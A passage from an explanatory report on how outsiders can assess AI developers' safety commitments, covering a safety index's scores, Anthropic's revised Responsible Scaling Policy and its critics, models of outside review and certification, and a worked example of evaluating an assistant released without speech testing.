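| Weight security | 17% on average; 11 companies scored zero |
| Reporting by outsiders | 34% on average; eight companies scored zero |
| Watermarks and provenance | 92% on average |
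| Public reporting | All 16 companies reported their models' abilities, and all but Apple reported inappropriate uses |
| Research on societal risks | Only Google and Inflection documented trust and safety teams with enough resources or authority |
| Help with society's problems | No company showed that it helped citizens understand the technology |

Wang and colleagues give the average score for weight security as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, but only the lower figure fits their other data. With three indicators and 16 companies, there were 48 possible points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, and Amazon and Google must have earned one each, since they scored above zero but below the top three. The total is therefore 8 of 48 points, or 16.7%.

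A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The companies hadn't promised to publish such evidence, except under the public reporting commitment. Some also develop few models, so they may have had few weights to protect. However, for each of the three indicators, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. Only Anthropic, for instance, mentioned a programme against insider threats.

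The high score for watermarks is misleading for a different reason. Half the companies made no models that produced audio or images, and they received full marks because the promise didn't apply to them. The other eight averaged 84%. A text-only developer could therefore score 100%, then fall to zero just by adding speech. A standard should record "not applicable" separately from "met", and require a new answer whenever the developer adds a modality.

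The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The members are also among the largest developers, with more staff to test models and write about the testing, so membership may not explain the difference. The study also cannot show whether the pledges changed what any company did, because it has no scores from before they signed.

### When the promise itself changes

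Anthropic described its original Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment and separated what the company planned to do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Protection against theft by state-backed hackers, for example, moved from Anthropic's own promises to its recommendations for the industry.

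Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but they had moved slowly. It also doubted that one company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

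Williams and Freund defend the change with reservations in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the research organisation GovAI that gives their personal views. They point out that the old policy already had an escape clause in a footnote. The clause first covered only an extreme emergency, but the policy's second version broadened it so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund prefer an honest account of these limits to a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to keep.

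They still think that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A risk report that admits to high risk while justifying a release won't send the strong warning that a pause would have. They also note that Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards that it could lower if rivals did less, but now starts with weaker ones and raises them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. They think it could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

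The Index's reviewers were harsher, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They also criticised OpenAI for letting competitors' behaviour affect its requirements, and Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause. They feared that clauses tied to competitors would start a race to the bottom.

That fear is reasonable, but Anthropic's change in February can't explain all of these clauses, because OpenAI adopted its own ten months earlier, in April 2025. Williams and Freund's case for honesty is persuasive, but it depends on what Anthropic discloses in its risk reports and whether outsiders can check it. Anthropic has since added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, which gives an assessor almost nothing to test. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have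 expressed support for a possible pause in frontier development, but only if leading companies in several countries stop together on terms that everyone can verify.

An assessor also needs to know which commitments applied when a model was released. Anthropic keeps its previous policies online with marked-up comparisons, so anyone can see that a model released on 1 June 2026 came under version 3.3. A standard could require every developer to keep such an archive, name the version that applied to each release and explain any commitment it had withdrawn in the previous year.

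### Self-declaration, outside review and certification

| | Self-declaration | Outside review | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Low, though auditors who report to the board help | Depends on who chooses the reviewers and controls the text | Potentially high, if another body supervises the certifiers |
| Access | Complete | Whatever the developer allows | Whatever the scheme requires |
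| Cost | Lowest | High each time, because experts have to examine a new argument | High at first, then probably lower for repeat checks |
| Main conflict of interest | The developer wants to release its model | The reviewers may want the developer to invite them back | The certifier wants the developer's repeat business |

Self-declaration works best when the developer has said in advance what would count as success. Anthropic has a public page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, and it also grades itself against a published list of safety goals. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company achieved this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with recent bounties. The comparison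 makes the claim more credible, but Anthropic itself judged whether the internal findings met the test of being "more substantial in aggregate".

An outside reviewer can examine a judgement like that if the reviewer is free to disagree. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. Under the policy, reviewers also shouldn't depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the choice of reviewer. However, unless the trust asks for a full outside review, the policy requires one only if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report has significant redactions. Anthropic's executives, board or trust decide whether the redactions are significant.

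The Index's reviewers considered outside testers less independent when developers paid them, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. Reviews that developers don't pay for avoid this conflict of interest, but someone else has to fund them, and a small nonprofit can't review every release. Developers could instead pay into a common fund that assigns the reviewers, so that a reviewer who reached an unwelcome conclusion wouldn't lose the next contract.

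Certification needs criteria agreed in advance, like those accountants use to check a company's books. In its reviews, METR instead judges whether an argument is convincing. Certification therefore suits watermarks, metadata and filters, while expert review suits dangerous abilities better for now. A certificate must also name the model version and modalities it covers.

### Assessing a release that leaves out speech

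Suppose the company in the example releases a smaller assistant that accepts typed text, photographs and speech, and answers in text or in speech that it generates directly. Its system card reports tests with text and photographs but none with speech. An outside assessor compares five of the company's claims with the evidence.

| Claim | Evidence in the system card | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant refuses harmful biological requests | One harmful answer to 300 typed requests, and four to 300 requests with photographs | For text and photographs |
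| It gives novices no significant help with biological weapons | Low scores on expert-written questions with text and images, using a version without refusals | Partly, for text and photographs |
| A filter checks every answer | The filter caught 270 of 300 harmful written answers | For written answers |
| The assistant speaks only in stock voices | A description of the voice settings | No |
| Outside evaluators tested it before release | A letter with the evaluators' names and the dates | Yes, but the letter doesn't list the inputs they used |

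The refusal results are fairly strong. If the trials were independent, the assessor can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1.6% for typed requests and about 3% for requests with photographs. These figures do not cover spoken requests.

The omission might have an innocent explanation, so the assessor asks how speech reaches the model. If software transcribed it first, some of the results for typed text would carry over, and the company would mainly need to show that the transcripts were accurate. The company replies that the model processes speech directly, and that its staff tried 60 harmful spoken requests and saw no harmful answers. That would put the failure rate below about 5%, but only if the staff used the released version and judged the answers correctly. The assessor therefore asks for the recordings and the test records, along with:

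- results for 300 spoken requests that match the typed ones, from the released version
- a test of the output filter with 300 harmful spoken answers
- attempts to make the assistant imitate people who have agreed to take part
- a small trial in which novices do a harmless laboratory task with spoken help
- the outside evaluators' full report, including the inputs they used and any limits on what they could publish
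- the incident log from trial users, with spoken and typed conversations listed separately.

Until this evidence arrives, the assessor can confirm the refusal results for text and photographs but can't approve the whole product. The company could release the assistant with speech switched off. If the company releases speech anyway, the assessor's statement should list speech as "not tested" next to the results for text and photographs, so that a customer who reads only the summary sees the gap.
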